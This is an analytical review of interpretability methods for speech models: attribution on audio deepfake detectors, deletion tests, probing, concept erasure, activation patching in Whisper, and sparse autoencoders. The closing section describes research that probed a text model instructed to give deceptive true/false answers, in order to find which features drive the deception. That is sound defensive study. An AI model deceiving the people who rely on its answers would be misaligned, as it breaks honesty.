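Nobody can annotate fake speech in the same way, because listeners often can't hear what distinguishes it from real speech. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared four attribution methods on a detector that combines wav2vec2 with a classifier called AASIST. Grad-CAM weights the activations of a convolutional layer by their gradients. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP both estimate Shapley values. GATR, which they developed, combines attention weights with gradients. On one genuine recording, DeepSHAP highlighted mainly the pauses, while GradientSHAP highlighted mainly the speech.

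To find out which method to believe, they first multiplied each recording by its attribution scores, scaled so that the highest was 1. Audio with a score near 1 kept its volume, and audio with a score near 0 almost disappeared. If *p* is the detector's confidence in the correct class before this change and *q* is its confidence afterwards, the usual faithfulness scores are

average drop = average of max(0, *p* − *q*) / *p*

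average increase = share of recordings with *q* > *p*

average gain = average of max(0, *q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

input fidelity = share of recordings whose predicted class stays the same

A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25%, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 is a gain of 50%. A good explanation should have a low drop and high increase, gain and fidelity. One reason to report all four is that a useless explanation can do well on some of them. If a method gave every moment a score of 1, the recording would not change, so the drop would be 0 and the fidelity 1, but the increase and gain would be 0.

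Grinberg and colleagues also ran two deletion tests. In the first, they replaced the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of each recording with noise and measured the detector's equal error rate, which should rise if the method has found the evidence the detector uses. In the second, they replaced the lowest-scoring parts instead, and the error rate should stay low. They summarised each test by the area under the error-rate curve.

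The last test used PartialSpoof, a dataset of recordings that are partly genuine and partly fake, with each part labeled. A detector that classifies such a recording as fake should rely on the fake parts. In the table below, the first four columns of results come from ASVspoof 2019 and the last two from PartialSpoof.

| Method | Highest-scoring parts replaced (higher is better) | Lowest-scoring parts replaced (lower is better) | Average drop | Input fidelity | Share of attribution on fake parts | Share of top-ranked moments in fake parts |
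|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 0.35% | 0.998 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 5.68% | 0.945 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 9.43% | 0.959 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 10.57% | 0.882 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

GradientSHAP did best when noise replaced the highest-scoring parts and worst at finding the fake parts. It was the only method that gave genuine parts more attribution per moment than fake ones. Grinberg and colleagues chose GATR by majority vote because it did best on four of the six faithfulness and deletion scores. But three of those four scores come from the same altered recordings, so they aren't independent. On a second dataset with more realistic recordings, GATR came last when noise replaced the highest-scoring parts, scoring 25.75 compared with 42.41 for GradientSHAP.

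The results on partly fake recordings are weaker than they look, because an uninformative method would also put some attribution on the fake parts. How much depends on the share of the audio that is fake, *s*, which can be estimated from another of the published scores. Relative to the overall average, and after rescaling, GATR's attribution was 1.000 higher in fake parts and 0.703 lower in genuine parts. Weighted by duration, these differences must cancel out:

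*s* × 1.000 = (1 − *s*) × 0.703, so *s* = 0.41

A method that spread its scores evenly would therefore put about 41% of them on the fake parts, and the four methods put 40% to 45% there. The 41% is a rough estimate, because the published shares may be averages over recordings of different lengths. GATR's 0.51 for the top-ranked moments is clearer evidence that it finds fake speech. A low score doesn't prove that a method is wrong, because the detector may need only one fake stretch, or may react to the joins between real and fake audio.

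### Reference explanations from paired recordings

A follow-up study made more detailed reference explanations without asking anyone to annotate audio. Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations*, used real recordings and copies made by a vocoder, the part of many speech synthesisers that turns a spectrogram into sound. The copy has the same speaker, words and timing, so the remaining differences are traces of the vocoder. They smoothed both spectrograms, calculated

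difference = |copy − original| / |original|

at every time and frequency, and marked the highest 5% as the reference.

DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the model's layers, matched this reference poorly, with F1 scores (here a measure of overlap) between 4.2% and 8.3% on two datasets. Two unrelated maps that each mark 5% of a spectrogram have an expected F1 of 5%, so if the methods also marked 5%, they did little better than chance.

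Grinberg and colleagues then trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a map step by step, to predict the reference from the detector's internal activations. It reached F1 scores of 46% and 50%. Another version, which received only the spectrogram, reached 55% and 49%. Both models had trained on reference maps, so their advantage is unsurprising. The second version's scores show that a map can match the reference well without any information about what the detector does.

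The faithfulness tests kept the fake audio where a map highlighted it and filled in the rest from the genuine recording, rather than with silence or noise. If the highlighted traces reveal that the audio is fake, the detector should still call the mixture fake. On the VocV4 dataset, the detector kept its answer for 31% of recordings with the diffusion maps and at most 8% with the other methods. On LibriSeVoc, the figures were 10% with the diffusion maps and 12% with GradientSHAP. The diffusion model did not lead on any of the four faithfulness scores there, although both diffusion models beat the other methods on every overlap score.

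The results support a more limited conclusion than Grinberg and colleagues' claim that the detector uses the marked regions. Even on VocV4, the detector changed its answer for 69% of the mixtures, so much of the evidence must have been outside those regions. A detector doesn't necessarily rely on the biggest differences between a copy and its original.

### When the replacement is a cue

Few recordings have a genuine counterpart, so researchers usually have to replace audio with a substitute such as silence or noise. Silence can be a cue, as in ASVspoof 2019, and so can noise if the model responds to background sound. Grinberg and colleagues chose noise because their detector had been trained on noisy recordings, which makes the altered audio closer to its training data, but long stretches of pure noise are still unlike normal speech.

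A recent set of masking tests also shows how much the choice of measure matters. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová et al., 2026) applied integrated gradients to three detectors built on WavLM, a speech model similar to HuBERT. Three researchers listened to 100 recordings and labelled the highest-scoring regions. They judged that AASIST relied mainly on pauses and background sound, CA-MHFA on individual speech sounds, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum.

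Staněk and colleagues then masked these cues in the full ASVspoof 5 test set. They masked silence by moving the representation of each silent frame 90% of the way to the average silent frame in genuine speech. They masked loud phonemes by replacing each loud frame with the average of the nearest unmasked frames.

| Detector | Original equal error rate | Error rate with silence masked | Fakes accepted at the original threshold with silence masked | Error rate with loud phonemes masked |
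|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.06% | 5.08% | 99.99% | 17.81% |
| CA-MHFA | 5.26% | 5.32% | 5.50% | 5.17% |
| SLS | 3.98% | 4.54% | 47.01% | 4.03% |

Masking silence had a small effect on AASIST's equal error rate but a severe effect by the other measure, because the equal error rate allows a new threshold after the masking. Suppose genuine recordings score about 2, fakes score about 8, and the detector rejects anything above 5. If masking lowers every score by 6, all the fakes pass, but a threshold of −1 would separate the two groups as well as before. The share of genuine recordings that AASIST rejected also fell, from 4.06% to 0.01%, which shows that something close to this happened.

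The result shows that AASIST's scores depend heavily on the silent frames. Staněk and colleagues also take it as direct confirmation that AASIST evaluates background sound, but the new frames came from genuine speech and may have acted as evidence that every recording was genuine. The small rise in the equal error rate suggests that AASIST could still distinguish real from fake speech using other information.

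More surprisingly, masking loud phonemes did not harm CA-MHFA, the supposed phoneme detector, but more than quadrupled AASIST's error rate. Staněk and colleagues suggest that CA-MHFA used other consonants and word boundaries instead, and that AASIST treated the edit itself as a sign of fake speech. Both explanations are plausible. CA-MHFA had seemed especially sensitive to sounds such as *s*, and masking the loudest frames may miss many of these. But the test can't confirm or refute the labels if an unchanged error rate can mean that the detector used other cues and a much higher one can mean that it reacted to the edit. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen speech frames would show how much the editing itself raises the error rate.

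Researchers sometimes look for systematic patterns in the scores instead. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* compares the scores of individual phonemes across the systems that generated the fakes. The largest difference was for the vowel in "go", where the generating system explained 13.5% of the variation in scores. This is evidence that the scores respond to how the speech was made, but weaker evidence that the detector relied on that vowel. Synthesisers differ in many ways, so a method that only tracked the sound could also produce differences.

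### Cues that hide each other

Redundant cues can make a deletion test fail even if the replacement is perfect. Suppose a fake clip contains a buzz in one vowel and a click at the end. One detector classifies the clip as fake if it contains either sound, and another does so only if it contains both.

| Audio | Fake score if either cue is enough | Fake score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | 0.9 | 0.9 |
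| Buzz deleted | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Click deleted | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both deleted | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the first detector, as with the repeated "heat" earlier, deleting one segment at a time would suggest that neither cue matters. A cumulative test works better because it deletes segments in ranked order without restoring them. If a method ranks the buzz first and the click second among 20 segments, the score falls after two deletions, but if it ranks the click last, the score doesn't fall until all 20 are gone. Researchers can also keep one cue and delete everything else. The buzz alone gives the first detector a score of 0.9 and the second a score of 0.1, so it is enough for the first but not the second.

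Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, adapted a method from image classification, called Causal, that takes redundancy into account. It looks for a set of other segments that the researcher can delete without changing the output, but whose deletion makes the segment in question necessary. If the smallest such set contains *k* segments, then

responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

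For the detector that needs only one cue, removing the click makes the buzz necessary, so *k* = 1 and each cue has a responsibility of 1/2. For the detector that needs both, *k* = 0 and each cue has a responsibility of 1. With three interchangeable cues, each would have a responsibility of 1/3. Checking every combination of 20 segments would take 2²⁰ (about a million) model runs, so the method starts with large segments and repeatedly divides them into smaller ones.

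Wu and colleagues tested it on 100 recordings and three speech recognisers. They built each explanation by adding frames in order of importance until the recogniser produced the original transcript from those frames alone. When the transcript had to match exactly, the explanations covered 92% of the frames on average, and 98% of the frames stayed the same from one recogniser to another. Chance alone would produce much of that agreement, because two random selections of 92% of the frames would have about 92% in common. Explanations this large also do little to identify which parts matter most, though a complete transcript may depend on nearly all the speech.

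### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

A study outside speech shows how a deletion test can favour one kind of attribution. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects faults from the sound of machines such as fans and valves. They divided each spectrogram into five bands of 1,600 hertz, set one band at a time to zero, and measured how much the model's output changed. They correlated these changes with the average attribution in each band.

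| Attribution method | Average correlation over 14 machine types |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, which masks small patches of the spectrogram | 0.884 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input | 0.400 |

Buck and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has an advantage because it works in almost the same way as the test. If zeros disrupt the model, they will distort both occlusion and the test in the same direction. Loudness may also contribute to the correlations. Deleting a loud band changes the input more than deleting a quiet one, and all four methods emphasised the low and middle frequencies, which usually had the most energy. Ranking the bands by energy, without using the model, would be a useful baseline.

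It is also unclear whether the test measured one fixed model. One passage describes retraining the model without each band, while another compares a model's output before and after the deletion. Retraining shows whether the task requires a band, but because a retrained model can learn to use the remaining bands, only a test on the original model shows whether that model uses the deleted one. The significance values also need caution, because for integrated gradients Buck and colleagues report a correlation of 0.353 as highly significant and one of 0.595 as not significant, which can't both be right if the two tests had the same number of observations.

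Staněk and colleagues tried a similar deletion on speech, reducing the energy between 1,000 and 1,600 hertz to a tenth. The error rates of their three detectors rose by less than 0.6 percentage points. The detectors may not need that band, or neighbouring frequencies may contain similar information.

### A theoretical limit on complete and linear methods

Researchers often favour integrated gradients and SHAP because of their mathematical properties. Both are complete, meaning that the feature scores φⱼ add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input *x*:

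Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − average *f*(baseline)

Both are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a feature's score is the same as if its own function were the whole model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the scores of any complete and linear method can be no better than guessing for answering some questions about a model.

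For example, suppose that the only feature a model uses is the volume of a background hum, which is 1 in the recording and 0 in the baseline. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Output at volume 0 | Output at volume 0.8 | Output at volume 1 | Effect of turning the hum up slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Output rises |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Output falls |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No change |

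Completeness requires the hum's score to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in all three. The score alone doesn't show whether a slightly louder hum would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem treats such a question as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit each hypothesis. For any rule based only on the attribution scores,

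specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better.

The result applies only to questions about what happens when one feature changes within some range around its current value. The baseline must include values outside that range, as a silent baseline usually does for audible speech. The set of possible models must include functions that behave in either way within the range and follow straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition. The user must also have no other information that rules out some of the models.

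This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce a model like B, so it doesn't prove that integrated gradients fails on any particular speech model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on eight datasets of tables and images. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance on both. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image features were single pixels, which are more like single audio samples than whole words, so these results are weaker evidence about word-level attribution.

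The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, which aren't complete. A gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, but removing a word is not a small change. The theorem also doesn't directly cover replacing a feature entirely with its baseline. In the hum example, removing the hum lowers the output by exactly its score, 0.5, but the score and the drop can differ when features interact. Integrated gradients gave each "heat" in the earlier example a score of 0.5, although silencing either one alone had no effect.

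Models that behave identically around an input can also receive different attribution scores. In a related finding, *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports that someone can deliberately alter an audio model's attribution maps without changing its predictions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. In their experiments, they established the right answers by setting one feature to 20 evenly spaced values around its original value and recording the output each time. Varying the hum's volume from 0.9 to 1.1 in this way would distinguish the three models in the example.

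## Testing whether a model uses the information that was found

Whisper sometimes transcribes speech where there is none. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 of music, noise and other non-speech sounds, focusing on non-speech sounds that Whisper transcribed as coherent words. They trained linear probes on the decoder's vector for the last token of each transcript. In layers 10 to 28, the probes separated speech from non-speech with 100% accuracy. The vectors therefore contained information that distinguished the two, yet Whisper had produced words for both. The probes may have relied on the text already produced, so the same information may not have been available when Whisper began transcribing.

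To test whether a model uses information, researchers change that information inside the model and measure the effect on the output. This lets them alter one layer, component or property while keeping the audio the same, which they can't do by deleting part of the recording.

### Why unused information stays in a model

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained text models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences from the models' vectors, using different verbs for training and testing. For one recurrent network trained only on past-tense sentences, probe accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for chance.

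Most of the information about tense came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors and trained the same kind of network on the full data, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A wav2vec2 speech recogniser also starts from pretrained weights, so it may retain information about the speaker from pretraining that it doesn't need for transcription.

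A probe's accuracy may also fail to predict how well a model performs. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 text models and tested whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. Scores from the structural probe, which reconstructs the links between words from distances, explained only about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models, a relationship that was not statistically significant. In the harder tests, they checked whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40% to 60% of cases. These results are good evidence against using probe scores to rank models by their grammar. They don't show that any particular model ignores syntax, because the models may differ in accuracy for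 other reasons.

### Erasing a property

LEACE, the erasure method that Krishnan and colleagues applied to gender in speech recognisers, changes each frame's vector **x** as follows:

**x**′ = **x** − **W**⁺**PW**(**x** − **x̄**)

Here **x̄** is the average vector. **W** transforms the space so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, **P** keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and **W**⁺ reverses the transformation. With two labels, **P** keeps one direction, so the method removes one of the 1,024 directions in each layer of large wav2vec2.

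Suppose that a layer has two numbers per frame. Two frames from women are (2, 2) and (2, −2), and two from men are both (−2, 0). The numbers are uncorrelated, and only the first differs on average between the groups. LEACE sets the first number to its overall average of 0, which leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2) for the women and (0, 0) for the men. Both groups now have the same average, so no linear classifier can get a lower cross-entropy loss than one that always gives the same prediction. But the square of the second number is 4 for the women's frames and 0 for the men's, so a non-linear probe can still separate them. A transformer layer contains non-linear steps too, which could make gender linearly readable again. This may be how the early layers in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment recovered it.

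Krishnan and colleagues had to work through the layers in order, because erasing information in one layer changes the vectors in all later ones. The word error rate rose more for HuBERT than for wav2vec2 on both corpora. On LibriSpeech, as described earlier, it rose substantially only for HuBERT. On TIMIT, which neither recogniser had trained on, it rose from 19.23% to 21.57% for HuBERT and from 23.96% to 24.18% for wav2vec2.

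HuBERT's extra errors may come from damage to other information. Women's voices are usually higher than men's, for example, so erasing gender can also remove information about pitch. If gender explains half the variance in a layer's representation of pitch, erasing gender removes at least that half, and the recogniser may make more errors because it needs pitch.

Krishnan and colleagues do not report a control erasure, which would show how much damage the procedure itself causes. A researcher could assign the speakers to two random groups, erase the difference between the groups from every layer, and repeat this many times. If error rates rose as much as they did when gender was erased, general damage would be the likely cause of both increases. Researchers should also report error rates separately for men and women, because an unchanged average could hide an improvement for one group and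 a decline for the other.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of removing a property. The researcher runs the model on a reference recording and stores the output of one component, such as an attention layer. They then run the model on the target recording, replace the same component's output with the stored one, and let the rest of the model continue from there. Glazer and colleagues write the replacement as

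**a**′ = (1 − α) **a**(target) + α **a**(reference)

where α = 0 leaves the activation unchanged and α = 1 replaces it completely. If the output changes, it depends on that component, at least for this pair of recordings.

Their first experiment concerned words that a recogniser transcribes incorrectly because of context. They synthesised 700 sentences that contained an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit better. They tested Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers, and Qwen2-Audio, which connects the same encoder to a large language model. When a model output the expected word instead of the spoken one, they patched in activations from white noise.

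| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a contextual error | 153 of 700 | 251 of 700 |
| Errors that patching corrected | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Corrected through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Corrected through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

Correcting an error by disrupting the encoder doesn't show that the error began there, because the same error may also be correctable through the decoder. Glazer and colleagues found that disrupting the encoder often restored the spoken word. They conclude that contextual expectations already arise in the encoder, whereas researchers often assume that the encoder processes sound and the decoder supplies the context. However, 130 sentences could be corrected through one part and 126 through the other. If the 136 corrected sentences include every one that either part could correct, then at least 130 +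 126 − 136 = 120 could be corrected through both.

Trying many patches also makes it more likely that one will correct a sentence by accident. The encoder has 64 places to patch, because each of its 32 layers has a self-attention block and a feed-forward block. Suppose a sentence counts as corrected when any patch works, and each patch has an independent 3% chance of changing "rice" to "lice" by accident. At least one patch would then succeed in 1 − 0.97⁶⁴ = 86% of sentences. The real chance is unknown, but the researchers could estimate it by applying the same patches to the 547 sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly and counting how many become wrong.

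In a second experiment, they studied repetition hallucinations in Whisper, using 102 Japanese and English recordings that tended to cause them. In each decoder layer, they replaced activations with those from a recording that caused no repetition, and separately set the activations to zero. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect. Changing cross-attention, through which the decoder receives information from the encoder, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases at layer 23 and in another 13% at layer 18. One of the 20 attention heads at layer 18, which calculate attention weights in parallel, suppressed repetition by 78.1% on its own.

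This is stronger evidence than the white-noise experiment because most of the components Glazer and colleagues tried had no effect. It still doesn't show that the fault lies in one place. If the percentages all refer to the same recordings, about 76 + 78 − 89 = 65% of cases could be fixed at either layer 23 or the one head in layer 18. They report how often the repetition stopped, but not how accurate the resulting transcripts were. A patch that cut the decoder off from the audio might replace a repetitive transcript with a short wrong one. Testing the chosen head on new recordings, including ordinary speech, would show whether it controls repetition without causing other errors.

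### The logit lens

A decoder normally turns only its last layer's vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same output weights to earlier layers:

**z** = **Er**

where **r** is a layer's vector after normalisation, **E** contains one row of weights for each token, and **z** contains the resulting scores. Suppose that the row for "rice" is (1, 0) and the row for "lice" is (0, 1). If the vector is (0.9, 0.4) at layer 20 and (0.5, 2.0) at layer 25, the lens shows "rice" ahead at layer 20 and "lice" ahead at layer 25. Nobody has to train a probe, so the result can't come from a probe that learned the task itself.

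Glazer and colleagues applied the lens to 100 recordings in each of six languages. In both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, the token that the model eventually chose had a low probability until about layer 20, then rose sharply. The earlier layers may still hold information about the token in a form that the output weights can't decode, because training fitted those weights to the last layer.

The same problem affects the encoder lens, which Glazer and colleagues developed to examine Whisper's encoder. They took the vectors from an intermediate layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation step, and passed the result directly to the decoder, skipping the remaining layers. Layers up to 22 mostly produced empty transcripts or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes produced a fluent sentence that started like the recording but then diverged from it. From layer 27 to layer 30,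 it often repeated itself, and only the last two layers gave accurate transcripts.

Glazer and colleagues also trained probes on the same layers, using synthesised words from categories such as fruits and clothing. The probes had to tell pairs of categories apart. For some pairs, accuracy was already high in layers 18 to 21, and average accuracy reached 85.6% in the last layer. A probe can be trained on any layer's representations, but the decoder was trained only on those of the last layer. An empty transcript is therefore weak evidence that a layer contains no information about words or meanings, and repetition at layer 30 may show only how the decoder responds to unfamiliar input.

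Patching and probing both indicate that the encoder contains more than sound, but the experiments measured different things. The probes separated categories of isolated words, while the patches corrected errors caused by sentence context. The probe results are also inconsistent. The main text reports 97.0% accuracy for four accents at encoder layer 22, but the appendix gives 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25.

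In the decoder, the three methods agree less closely about depth than their main results suggest. A probe for distinguishing perfect transcripts from very poor ones did best at layer 22, the lens showed tokens emerging after layer 20, and patching reduced repetition at layers 18 and 23. But the probe was already 90.0% accurate at layer 10, compared with 93.3% at layer 22, a difference of only three or four recordings in a test set of roughly 100. The probe also used a vector from the end of the transcript, after any error had occurred. Only patching measured whether changing a layer changes the transcript.

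### Attention and the spelling of French words

Readers often take a large attention weight as a sign that one word influenced another. To check this, a researcher needs a case where the influential word is known, such as French homophones. *Livre* and *livres* sound the same, so a recogniser can spell the second word of *les livres* correctly only by using *les*, which Mohebbi and colleagues call the cue in their study of these homophones.

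As formulas, the three measures of context mixing introduced earlier score the contribution of word *j* to word *i* as follows:

attention weight = α*ᵢⱼ*

attention norm = ‖α*ᵢⱼ* **v***ⱼ***W**‖

value zeroing = 1 − cos(**x***ᵢ*, **x***ᵢ* without *j*)

Here **v***ⱼ***W** is the vector that word *j* passes on, and **x***ᵢ* is the vector of word *i* at the end of the layer. All three measures average over the frames of each word, and the first two also average over the attention heads.

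In an invented example, a silent pause has an attention weight of 0.6 and passes on a vector of length 0.5, while the cue has a weight of 0.2 and passes on a vector of length 4. Multiplying weight by length gives attention norms of 0.3 for the pause and 0.8 for the cue, which reverses their order. The cue's contribution may still have little effect, because the layer adds it to the word's own vector. If the word's own vector is (1, 0) and the cue adds (0, 0.8), removing the cue changes the direction substantially, and value zeroing gives 0.22. If the word's own vector is (10, 0), value zeroing gives 0.003 for the same contribution. In a real model, value zeroing also includes the effect of the feed-forward network at the end of the layer.

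Mohebbi and colleagues selected 1,000 recordings in which five recognisers had transcribed both the cue and the target word correctly. Three were versions of Whisper, and two were wav2vec2 models fine-tuned on French. For each measure, they calculated the cue's share of the total score across all words in the sentence.

In the wav2vec2 model pretrained on 53 languages, attention norm and value zeroing attributed a large share of the contribution to the cue in the middle layers, particularly layers 10, 12 and 15. In a randomly initialised version, the cue's share was low in every layer. In the medium version of Whisper, the encoder scores were mostly no higher than those of an untrained model, but in the decoder both measures showed that the cue's written form contributed strongly. Raw attention weights were nearly uniform and did not single out the cue.

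In the encoders, the accuracy of probes for singular and plural rose sharply at layer 10 of the wav2vec2 models and layer 20 of medium Whisper, where the cue's contribution had also risen. In Whisper's decoders, however, accuracy was nearly perfect even with random weights, probably because the probe could identify the written word. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the decoder uses agreement with the cue.

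To test the effect on the output, Mohebbi and colleagues silenced the cue in the audio. The wav2vec2 models became much less confident in the correct spelling, but Whisper's confidence barely changed. It fell sharply when they left the audio intact and replaced the written cue in Whisper's earlier output with an unknown token. Value zeroing had therefore identified the right source in both kinds of model. The test doesn't show that Whisper can do without the spoken cue, because the researchers supplied the correct written cue even when they silenced the spoken one. In normal use, Whisper would first have to transcribe *les* from the audio.

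These results are good evidence against using average attention weights as explanations, but weaker evidence about individual heads. If one head out of 16 gives the cue all its attention and the others give it none, the average weight is 1/16, even though that head may determine the spelling. French agreement is also a convenient case because a single word determines the answer, so measures that work here may do less well when several words provide the same cue.

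### Sparse autoencoders

Probing and erasure require a researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns features from the activations without labels, and the researcher then works out what each feature responds to. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) explains the usual motivation for SAEs, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If so, a single number in a vector may respond to several unrelated features.

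An SAE turns a layer's vector **h** into a longer list **f** and then tries to rebuild the original:

**f** = σ(**W**₁**h** + **b**₁)

**ĥ** = **W**₂**f** + **b**₂

The function σ sets most entries in the list to zero, for example by keeping only the *k* largest values. Each column of **W**₂ is the direction of one feature. Training makes **ĥ** as close as possible to **h**, so the SAE learns to approximate every vector as a sum of a few directions.

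*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each SAE had 6,144 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the layer, and about 50 features were active at a time. Some features responded to laughter or whispering, and others to the beginning or end of speech.

If these features belong to the speech model, another SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Aparin and colleagues trained a second SAE with a different random seed and counted two features as a match if they were usually active on the same audio. These are the results for HuBERT:

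| Layer | Features with a match in the second SAE | Share of 6,144 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

They write in their summary that over 50% of features remain consistent, but among these layers that is true only of the last two. Studies of SAEs on other models suggest that stability also depends on how the SAE is trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds for one SAE trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with *k* = 64, but almost none with *k* = 256. A feature that appears with only one seed may still be a useful description of the activations, but it is poor evidence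 of a unit that the model uses.

Another important check is to repeat the analysis on an untrained model, which Aparin and colleagues' main results don't include. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 had very few stable features, yet automatic descriptions of their features could still score well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also studied text models and reached the conclusion in its title. So a convincing description of a speech feature is not enough to show that the feature came from training the speech model. Loudness or a steady tone could produce recognisable features even in an untrained network.

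The scoring rule can also make features look more informative than they are. Aparin and colleagues labelled each feature with the phoneme present in most of the frames that activated it, then counted a new frame as correct if any active feature had the right label. Accuracy was 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. If 50 active features each had a random label from 39 phonemes, at least one would match by chance in 1 − (38/39)⁵⁰ = 73% of frames. The true chance level is probably different because some features have no label and some phonemes are more common than others. Shuffling the labels would measure it.

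Aparin and colleagues removed and changed the SAE's features to find out what they do. In recordings of spoken letters, removing the 1,152 features most closely associated with "A" almost completely prevented a classifier from recognising the letter, but the classifier still recognised the other vowels well. Those features make up 19% of the total, so the SAE had not isolated the letter in just a few features. The test also measured the performance of a separate classifier, not the output of the speech model.

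A second test did change what Whisper calculates. The researchers selected 100 SAE features that predicted when Whisper would treat non-speech audio as speech, and shifted each one in the opposite direction. Averaged over three datasets, the share of non-speech recordings that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37% to about 12%, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. A simpler method, which adds a single vector without using SAE features, reduced the false detections only to about 22%, but with a slightly lower word error rate of 5.3%.

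This shows that the features can influence Whisper, but not that each feature's label is correct. The main results include no comparison with 100 randomly chosen features. They also measure false detections using Whisper's internal estimate that a recording contains no speech, rather than by counting invented words in the transcripts.

Other 2026 speech studies also combine descriptions with interventions. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) named features of audio-language models with automatic captions and tested them with human evaluation and steering (shifting activations to change the output). *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels features of the speech synthesiser CosyVoice3 from the text or audio that activates them most strongly, and evaluates the labels on held-out examples. To study prosody, *Represented but Ignored*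 selects features by their estimated effect on the answer and then clamps them (fixes them at chosen values). Human evaluation tests whether a description is plausible, but steering or clamping is needed to test whether the feature affects the output.

### Features that a probe uses and features that the model uses

A direction found by a probe can affect the output without every part of it doing so. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to separate the parts. They studied a text model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively when judging statements as true or false. A linear probe with weights **w** calculates **w** · **h**, which the SAE divides approximately into

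**w** · **h** ≈ Σ *fᵢ* (**w** · **d***ᵢ*)

where *fᵢ* is the activation of feature *i* and **d***ᵢ* is its direction. A feature can point in nearly the same direction as the probe but contribute nothing because it is rarely active.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features once by their alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. The researchers then subtracted sets of features from the activations and counted how often the answer changed. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing 28 features that ranked highly in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers. Removing 28 that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 8.5%, and removing random features changed 1.0%.

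The shared features had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The probe-only features still had a much larger effect than random ones, so they do play some part in the output. The difference was also smaller in the held-out test than in the headline comparison of up to 27% and 6%. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that alignment with a probe is a poor guide to which features matter most.

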